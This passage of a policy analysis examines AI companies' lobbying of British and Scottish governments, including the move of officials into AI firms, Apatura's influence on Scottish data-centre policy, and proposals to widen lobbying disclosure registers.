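The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that team members had built in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 Reuters stories. The most common justification for companies' behaviour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

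Those totals depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The team chose the forum articles because they were about capture, so the 40 percent figure is weak evidence of how often companies lobby. The Reuters figure may be low only because Reuters covers summits and lawsuits more often than private conversations.

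The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. They agreed on some mechanisms for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

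Birhane and colleagues say that their results can't show whether any of these methods affected regulation. Zeerak Talat, who worked on the study, said in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal relationship between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, though one "seems to hint at" the other (*AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'*, 2026). The paper nevertheless urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than its method supports.

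One of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing". A minister who says that red tape holds back growth could fall under this heading whether the idea came from an AI company or the minister had believed it for 30 years, so the study can't separate influence from prior agreement. It is more useful as a checklist of ways companies might exert influence, most of which wouldn't appear in a list of meetings.

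### Officials and advisers who join AI companies

Companies can also gain influence by hiring people from government. A former official knows how a department makes decisions and whom to call. An official who hopes for such a job might treat a company leniently while still in office, which would not appear in meeting records.

Spotlight found that AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants. EuropeanPowell describes these as 38 appointments of former ministers and officials between July 2024 and September 2026, nine of them from DSIT. If the figure counts appointments rather than people, someone like Rishi Sunak, who advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, could appear twice.

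The number is large but not unusual for British politics. It is about 17 a year, whereas Democracy for Sale's *Palantir among arms giants snapping up ex-Tory defence ministers* counted more than 30 former Conservative defence ministers and senior civil servants who took defence industry jobs in a single year. The Conversation's *Most special advisers become lobbyists after leaving government* reports that most of 521 special advisers who served between 1997 and 2017 went into corporate lobbying. The 2024 election also put many Conservative ministers and advisers out of work while AI companies were expanding.

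Susan Hawley of Spotlight told The Nerve, for a report on Palantir's recruitment, that there was "no doubt" companies hired officials for privileged insight and commercial advantage. A company could reply that it needs staff who understand regulation, and that a former official who explains the rules to engineers may never lobby anyone. George Osborne, who left the Treasury in 2016, has joined OpenAI, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. The job can hardly be a reward for decisions he made as chancellor ten years ago, but his contacts may still be useful.

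openDemocracy found that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty had sent senior staff to work in DSIT. In one case the Blair institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme and immediately lent that person back to the same job. Secondments give departments skills they lack, but they also put someone with an outside employer inside the team that writes the policy, which is much closer access than a visitor gets.

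#### The rules on jobs after office

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules* apply to ministers, civil servants and special advisers for one or two years after they leave, depending on seniority. One aim is to avoid the suspicion that a job is a reward for past favours. Permanent secretaries and directors general must seek advice from the Civil Service Commission, according to the Institute for Government. Former office-holders may have to accept conditions, such as a two-year ban on lobbying the government.

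The rules are hard to enforce against anyone determined to ignore them. The Institute for Government points out that, without new legislation, the government cannot force former ministers to repay severance money. A lobbying ban also does not stop a new employee from telling colleagues how a department works or which arguments persuade its ministers.

Imran Shafi was DSIT's director of AI opportunities before he became chief strategy officer of the British arm of Nscale, a data centre company, in June 2025. Nscale had met ministers in December 2024. DSIT's published advice on the appointment shows that Shafi went through the official procedure. The sequence is a reason to ask about Nscale's earlier dealings with the department, but it isn't evidence that Shafi favoured the company.

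#### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Clifford's case drew more criticism because his two jobs overlapped. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had hired him as managing director of international affairs. He was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science, including AI. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest".

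The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain an advantage from ARIA's information. Clifford still decided to resign on 6 September. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, and barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

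In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) argued that an Anthropic executive should never have had access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford said that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for "real agency" over how they use AI. Clifford also said that the resignation was meant to keep the new job from distracting from ARIA's work and, in a reply to Darling, that nobody had asked for the resignation.

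The overlap created a real conflict, but it came more than 18 months after the Action Plan, so it can't show that Anthropic influenced the plan. Clifford's investments are more directly relevant to that period. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Clifford had interests in almost 500 technology companies while advising on AI policy, and that the government did not publish them. This doesn't prove that Clifford wrote any recommendation for profit, since someone who invests in technology companies probably believes in them already. But readers of the plan needed to know about its author's investments to weigh its advice properly.

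### Scottish policy on very large data centres

In 2026, Scotland changed its policy on "hyperscale" data centres, the very large kind that AI requires, while a developer and environmental campaigners were both pressing the government. Emails and minutes show what the developer asked for and how officials responded, so this case tests influence better than a count of meetings does.

The Scottish Government has backed "green" data centres since 2021. In 2023 it made them "national developments", so a developer still needs planning permission but doesn't have to prove that Scotland needs the project. Ministers never defined "green". They did much of the work on this policy in 2022, before the rush to build for AI. By July 2026 developers had proposed 24 hyperscale sites, according to Holyrood's *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres over environmental concerns* (2026), while TI-UK puts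 the number at up to 23. Building all the data centres proposed in Scotland would more than double the country's electricity demand.

The Ferret's *What makes a data centre 'green'?* describes lobbying by Apatura, the company behind more Scottish data centre proposals than any other. On 30 April an official discussed the definition of "green" with Apatura at a drinks event the company had organised in Glasgow, and five days later asked to see its work. Apatura sent a charter it had drawn up with other industry groups and asked for "a short supportive quote". The charter calls for renewable energy, efficient buildings, low water use, reuse of waste heat and local benefits. Project Scotland (2026) presents the industry's case that data centres can help sustainability, for example by heating nearby homes.

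On 8 May another official invited Apatura to help promote Scotland to investors in London. On 17 June a cross-government working group discussed whether to endorse the charter. One member found it "broadly consistent with our approach". Others said it lacked "quantified standards" and would have preferred a document from a wider trade body. The government did not endorse the charter.

Kat Jones, director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, said the government had not consulted any environmental charity about the definition, and that Apatura had a "huge conflict of interests". Apatura replied that the correspondence was a normal part of developing policy. The company said it wanted to fill a gap and had not sought preferential treatment for its projects.

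Campaigners were also making demands. In May, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *Hyperscale AI data centres briefing and recommendations* (2026) called for a full environmental impact assessment of every proposed data centre. Councils had been deciding case by case whether to require one, and Action to Protect Rural Scotland's *Data centres in the Scottish planning system would double Scotland’s energy demands* lists Apatura proposals of 300 and 550 megawatts for which they had required none. In the summer, the national council of the governing Scottish National Party backed a moratorium.

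The government then tightened the rules. In August the public finance minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, told councils to notify ministers of any application above 50 megawatts, and required an assessment for Apatura's scheme at Wester Hermiston, near Edinburgh. By late September ministers had extended the assessment requirement to all new proposals above 50 megawatts and promised national planning guidance. In *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), a letter to Goodlad, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland welcomed these steps but asked whether the rule covered existing applications, as Goodlad had told Parliament it did.

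| Issue | What Apatura sought | What campaigners sought | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "green" | Public support for its charter | A strict definition covering only small centres that support broadband | No definition |
| Environmental assessments | No known request | Assessments for all data centres | Required above 50 megawatts |
| Pending applications | No known request | A moratorium | No formal moratorium, though decisions were meant to wait for guidance |
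| National guidance | Clear and consistent standards | Guidance with a strict definition | Promised |

Campaigners got more of what they had asked for in 2026 than Apatura did. The company had officials' attention for weeks but did not get a quote. The assessment rule also applies to schemes of the size that Apatura builds, though the company may not have opposed it. The promise of guidance doesn't favour either side, because both wanted guidance but disagreed about what it should say.

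It is less certain that campaigners caused the change. Their demands, local protests and the party vote all came before it, so public pressure may have worked. But the policy was also out of date, and ministers might have revised it once they saw how many applications were arriving. Developers also kept their most valuable advantage, the national status that "green" data centres have had since 2023. Apatura's lobbying in 2026 came too late to explain the original decision to grant that status, and the emails from that spring don't show who influenced it.

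The Scottish Parliament's Climate Action Committee is still examining data centres. After six evidence sessions, it wrote to ministers about their energy and water use, emissions, noise and electronic waste, according to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres* on 2 December. It was also concerned that some applicants hadn't explained what their data centres were for, and witnesses said the applicants might not be the companies that eventually ran them. An applicant's promise about clean power might then mean little once another company took over the site.

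The UK government took a different course that autumn with its Data Centre Covenant, which offers faster planning and grid connections to "strategic" data centres that meet five tests, including investment in local communities and environmental standards. In Alexander (2026), Jones dismisses the covenant as "completely lacking in teeth". Businesses had plenty of access to both governments, and most of the AI lobbying recorded in Scotland favoured more AI or more infrastructure, yet Scotland added a restriction while the UK government offered developers more help. Access alone therefore doesn't determine policy, although the two governments also differ in their powers, parties and voters.

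### Evidence that would establish influence

Successive drafts of a policy are among the best evidence of influence. If a department drops a strict rule from a draft soon after a company objects to it, the company's objection is the obvious explanation, but researchers would still have to check whether the Treasury or another department had made the same objection. Birhane and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose human rights protections grew weaker in successive drafts until they became optional. Industry took part in the drafting, but the weakening alone doesn't show which participant caused it.

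Text or figures that officials take from a company's submission are easier to trace. Foxglove traced the Cambois job estimate from QTS to a government announcement. This proves influence over what the government told the public, but to prove influence over the decision itself, researchers would need internal papers showing that ministers relied on the estimate when they chose the site. Palantir's WhatsApp note about GP records would also be much stronger evidence if its arguments later appeared in a health department plan.

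Researchers also need to include the lobbying that failed. If they start with policies that companies like and look back for meetings that preceded them, they will nearly always find some. A fairer method is to list everything a company requested, note what the government already intended, and count how many requests changed the result. In Apatura's case, the request for an endorsement would count as a failure.

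Scotland's planning guidance will allow a similar test. If it defines "green" under the charter's headings and sets no numerical limits, campaigners will say that Apatura wrote it, but the government may have favoured that approach already, since at least one official thought the charter matched it. A draft from before 6 May, when Apatura sent its charter, would show what officials had in mind. The working group also collected comments on the charter in a shared online document, and a researcher who obtained it could compare them with the final guidance.

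## Proposals to widen lobbying disclosure

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission (EIC) recommended that departments publish all special advisers' meetings with outside organisations, and that everyone who lobbies the UK government join a public register.

### The commission's review

Keir Starmer asked for the review on 11 March 2026, according to the government's press release, *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). Allegations about Peter Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein prompted the review. Mandelson co-founded Global Counsel, the lobbying firm that OpenAI hired.

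The EIC had not planned to review lobbying that year. But its chief executive, Stu Sterling, explains in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* that it was keen to do so because governments had not acted on many of its predecessor's recommendations. It published its report on 9 July. Durrant counts 37 recommendations in the report, most of them on lobbying and the others on jobs after government and ministers' financial interests.

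The proposed system, as Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) describes it, would work like this:

1. Every organisation that lobbies the government registers, whether it uses its own staff or consultants. Those not registered for VAT, and those for which lobbying is incidental to other work, lose their exemptions.
2. Lobbyists declare their clients, their meetings and other communications with government, the subjects, and how their organisation is funded.
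3. Departments enter their own lists of meetings every month, with fuller descriptions. The lists also cover special advisers' meetings, WhatsApp messages from lobbyists, and informal meetings such as those at party conferences.
4. The public searches both sets of entries on one website.
5. The Registrar fines lobbyists who break the rules. The EIC wants the government to consult on a higher maximum and suggests £75,000 in place of £7,500.

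Lobbyists would have to declare contact with many more people than consultants do now. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) quotes a list that adds special advisers, directors general, directors, non-executive directors and other advisers of similar rank, "paid or unpaid". Matt Clifford was an unpaid adviser when he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so companies that lobbied him might have had to declare it, depending on how the government ranked his role.

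The EIC also recommends that the government refuse lobbying meetings with organisations that have not registered. Losing meetings with ministers would probably worry a large AI company such as OpenAI more than the £75,000 fine, which it could easily pay.

If companies and departments both recorded each meeting, omissions would also be easier to find. Anyone could see when a company had declared a meeting with a minister that the department had not, and ask why. The current records are too inconsistent for this kind of check.

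### What ministers could do without an Act

A register of all lobbyists needs an Act of Parliament, because the 2014 Act covers only consultants. Ministers could use secondary legislation, which takes much less parliamentary time, to extend the consultants' register to lobbying of special advisers. Spotlight on Corruption (2026) notes that extending it to directors and directors general would take an Act.

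No statute governs the departments' lists, so ministers could change the *Ministerial Code* and the Cabinet Office guidance to require monthly publication, better descriptions, and entries for special advisers' meetings and informal messages. Spotlight wants the government to do this while it prepares a bill. TI-UK says departments have already moved to monthly publication for gifts and hospitality.

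Under the EIC's timetable, the government would publish each monthly return within two months. A meeting held on 1 January could appear by the end of March instead of the end of June.

These changes would matter more for counting AI lobbying than the Act would, because TI-UK's figures for UK ministers come from the departments' lists. Adding special advisers' meetings and WhatsApp messages to those lists would capture contacts like Varun Chandra's meetings with technology companies and Palantir's note about GP records. The Act would add lobbyists' own accounts of each contact, which would help show what they wanted.

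The shared website would need money as well as new guidance. The previous government promised a central register of ministers' meetings, but TI-UK told the EIC in April 2026 that its successor had not yet allocated funding for it.

### Transparency International UK and the Canadian model

TI-UK had asked for many of the same things in its April submission, including the registration of in-house lobbyists and better government lists on a single database. It was more specific about what lobbyists should report. Each month they would give the date, form and subject of every communication and name the officials involved. At least every six months they would state which law, policy or contract they wanted to influence and estimate their lobbying spending.

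TI-UK also wants organisations that lobby to name any former public officials among the staff involved. If Imran Shafi lobbied for Nscale, for example, the company would have to disclose that he used to work in government.

TI-UK suggests building on the Canadian register. The table uses TI-UK's comparison of lobbying laws.

| Register | In-house lobbyists | Special advisers | Members of parliament | Written messages | How often lobbyists report |
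|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered in registration details | Monthly |
| Ireland | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Every four months |
| Scotland | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Every six months |
| UK consultants' register | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Quarterly |

A witness told the Canadian parliamentary committee reviewing the country's lobbying rules that the OECD had scored them at twice the average of 62 countries, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. TI-UK is asking for more than those rules require. When they register, Canadian lobbyists disclose their use of written communication, whereas TI-UK wants a dated report of each email or letter. TI-UK's comparison also lists no Canadian duty to report spending, although Germany and the United States have one.

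Canada is reconsidering its own lobbying law. In *Modernizing the Lobbying Act* (2026), the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada asked for registration by default. The commissioner currently interprets the law as requiring an employer to register once its staff together lobby for eight hours in any four consecutive weeks.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* instead calls for a register like the European Union's, which would combine a wider range of information about lobbyists with the government's own disclosures. The EIC's proposal similarly covers how lobbyists' organisations are funded.

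TI-UK holds up Scotland's lobbying register as an example to Westminster, but it also wants to improve it. It wants the register to cover calls made with the camera off and meetings with senior civil servants, and it wants lobbyists to file returns more often than every six months. Even with these changes, the register would not cover emails or text messages, so a data centre developer could lobby a Scottish minister in writing without reporting it.

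### Three contacts under the present and proposed rules

The first two contacts in this table are between an AI company's own staff and the UK government. The third is between a company's paid lobbyist and a Scottish minister.

| Contact | Present rules | EIC's proposals | TI-UK's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A WhatsApp message asking a minister to widen a contract | Nobody has to publish it | The company declares it and the department lists it | The company reports the date, minister and subject that month |
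| A meeting with a special adviser about data centres | Nobody has to publish it | The company declares it and the department lists it | The company reports it that month |
| A call to a Scottish minister with the camera off | The lobbyist need not report it, on TI-UK's reading of the law | No change, because the proposals cover the UK government | The lobbyist reports it to the Scottish register |

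The department could start its half of the EIC's system without an Act, so the public could learn about the first two contacts before Parliament passed one. The company's half would have to wait for legislation.

Even then, an entry would be much less informative than the message itself. A department might list Palantir's note to Zubir Ahmed as "NHS data platform". The public would learn that the company had lobbied, but not that it wanted to include GP records. A journalist would still have to ask for the text, but would know that it existed.

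### Where campaigners want more

Unlock Democracy reported that it had joined Spotlight and TI-UK in welcoming the EIC's report and asking for a mandatory code of conduct for lobbyists. Scotland, Ireland, Canada and the EU have one. Britain's professional public relations bodies have their own codes, but lobbyists can avoid them by not joining. The EIC did not recommend a statutory code, though it said it might later review whether one was needed.

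The campaigners also want more transparency about the lobbying of MPs and peers. Spotlight is particularly concerned about the lobbying of opposition leaders and frontbench spokespeople. An AI company that expects a change of government has good reason to talk to the opposition about regulation, and the EIC's register would not record those conversations.

Several of Spotlight's other requests are relevant to AI. It wants departments to publish details of secondments, which would cover technology companies' staff working in the technology department. It also wants departments to list meetings with party donors that touch on policy, and suggests withholding bonuses from permanent secretaries whose departments publish poor data.

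The EIC recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for breaches of the rules on jobs after government, including sanctions against the companies that hire former officials, and publish a register of serious breaches. It did not recommend legal enforcement, which it feared would deter talented people from joining the civil service. Spotlight replies that the government arguably shouldn't employ people who are put off by clear rules. TI-UK wants binding fines and a lobbying ban of at least five years. Those terms might make it harder for a department to recruit AI engineers for short periods, though a lobbying ban would matter little to someone who only wanted to write software.

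### Objections to a full register

#### Small charities and firms

A company with a public affairs team can assign someone to fill in returns, but a charity with two employees has to take time from other work. Canada's experience suggests that this burden is real. In June 2026 a witness told its Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) that organisations have to monitor their contacts continuously, update their registration and check it against monthly reports. The witness cited a brief in which Imagine Canada, which speaks for charities, asked for a minimum threshold so that routine conversations about grants would not trigger these duties.

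The EIC proposes lower fees for smaller organisations, which would reduce their costs but not their paperwork. TI-UK would consider exemptions for people who do little to influence policy, and says any financial threshold should be low.

An hours threshold like Canada's would exempt a charity that meets a minister twice a year. Large companies would struggle to stay below eight hours because the test combines all their employees' time. The threshold would still miss a well-connected founder who needs only one phone call. Scotland instead exempts unpaid people and some small organisations, so Spotlight overstates the rules when it says that small businesses and charities already have to register there.

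The exemptions would matter most to groups that struggle to get any meeting. If the government refused to meet unregistered organisations, a residents' group opposing a data centre might have to register before asking to see a minister. A reform intended to reveal unequal access could then make access slightly more unequal. Parliament could prevent this by exempting volunteers, as Scotland does, but some of their meetings would then stay off the register.

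#### Parliamentary time

Governments have limited time for legislation, and lobbying reform has to compete with health, housing and the economy. Durrant says the EIC acknowledged this, and argues that a new prime minister has the best chance of making such changes before daily business takes over.

A narrower bill, the *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill* (2026), is already before the House of Lords. Baroness Hayter introduced it on 1 June to extend the 2014 Act to in-house lobbyists. It is a private member's bill without government sponsorship, and Parallel Parliament describes such bills as extremely unlikely to become law. Adding in-house lobbyists alone would still leave the register without the dates or subjects of lobbying.

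#### Confidential advice

Ministers need people to speak frankly to them. A data centre company may have to tell them how much power it needs or which sites it is considering, and a safety researcher may want to warn them of a weakness in an AI model before criminals learn about it. If every message led to a public entry, some people might say less, or move to channels that leave no record.

The previous government did not want to extend transparency to "letters, WhatsApp messages, impromptu phone calls or emails", according to City AM's *Bring WhatsApp out of the dark*. Campaigners for wider disclosure are not asking departments to publish the messages themselves. An entry giving only the company, date and subject would protect most confidential details.

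Even the fact that two parties are talking can be sensitive, for example when a developer is negotiating for land. Departments can already omit meetings that would be exempt under freedom of information law, and a register could let companies delay an entry in similar cases. The delay would need a limit to protect residents near a proposed site.

#### Better government lists instead

Ministers could also improve their own lists of meetings without changing the register. *Lobbying and Influence*, a House of Commons committee report prompted by the Greensill affair, took this position and recommended keeping the register limited to consultant lobbyists. Departments already know whom ministers met, so this approach would put no new burden on charities.

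It would also give researchers most of what they need to count AI meetings. But there would be no second record to expose omissions like Matt Hancock's drinks with David Cameron. A full register is worth its extra cost mainly because it would help catch such omissions and provide information about clients and funding that officials may not have.

Many lobbyists support a wider register. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) called the EIC's report "comprehensive and positive", according to The Mace's *New lobbying recommendations* (2026). The CIPR had already urged the EIC to go further than the standards committee's 2021 proposals, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New CIPR paper calls on lobbying review to go further*. Lobbying agencies also have a commercial reason to want a wider register, because they have to name their clients while in-house teams do similar work without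 registering.

#### Unequal access

Disclosure does not by itself give anyone access to ministers. Departments have published lists of ministers' meetings for years, and businesses have still dominated those of the economic departments. A fuller record would let the public see an imbalance like this sooner, perhaps while a policy was still open to change, but ministers would have to choose to act on it.

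Spotlight accepts this and wants the government to pair disclosure with other measures, such as approaching under-represented groups, running more inclusive consultations and holding citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies a question and makes recommendations. A register could help ministers judge whether those measures are working.

### The state of reform

In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told Parliament that the government would publish the review's findings and present a response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (2026). The decision has since passed to Andy Burnham.

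On 13 October the EIC sent Burnham its first *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*, which acknowledged progress but urged the government to speed up reform, including reform of lobbying regulation. Nine days later the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed" and that opportunities for major improvements were at risk.

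Chalmers credited the government with positive steps on political finance, local government and the independent adviser on ministers' conduct. On lobbying, the article describes a blueprint on the prime minister's desk but mentions no formal response. The campaigners had asked for a bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. Burnham could still meet that request, but publishing monthly lists and disclosing special advisers' meetings do not need a bill, so the slow start on those is harder to excuse.

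In Scotland, the changes in 2026 have mostly affected how the existing register works. The Scottish Parliament issued new guidance on combining returns, and TI-UK expected the registrar to relaunch the website with better functions on 8 May. Neither change would make lobbyists report ordinary phone calls, because the wording of the 2016 Act excludes them.

### How reform would change the count

Wider disclosure would make it harder to compare future years with 2022. For example, if TI-UK counted 500 AI-related engagements in one year, and the next year new rules added 200 meetings with advisers and officials and 800 messages to the same 500, the total would rise to 1,500. That is almost 36 times the 2022 figure of 42, but none of the rise from 500 would come from more lobbying.

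Researchers could avoid this by continuing to publish the old count alongside the new one. TI-UK's proposal that lobbyists state the form of each communication would help them separate meetings from messages. The shared website would also need a reliable way to link a company's entry to the department's entry for the same meeting, or a simple count would include the meeting twice. TI-UK recommends giving each organisation a unique identity in the data, which would make linking entries easier.

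Better descriptions could raise the count of ministers' formal meetings on AI even if ministers held no more of them, and sorting the records by type would not correct for this. If officials described meetings like Maggie Jones's with OpenAI more fully, a search for AI might find them for the first time. Departments could publish both the old short description and the new one for a year, so that researchers could measure how many meetings the short version missed and adjust later totals. Researchers still could not recover the messages and informal conversations that nobody listed in 2022.
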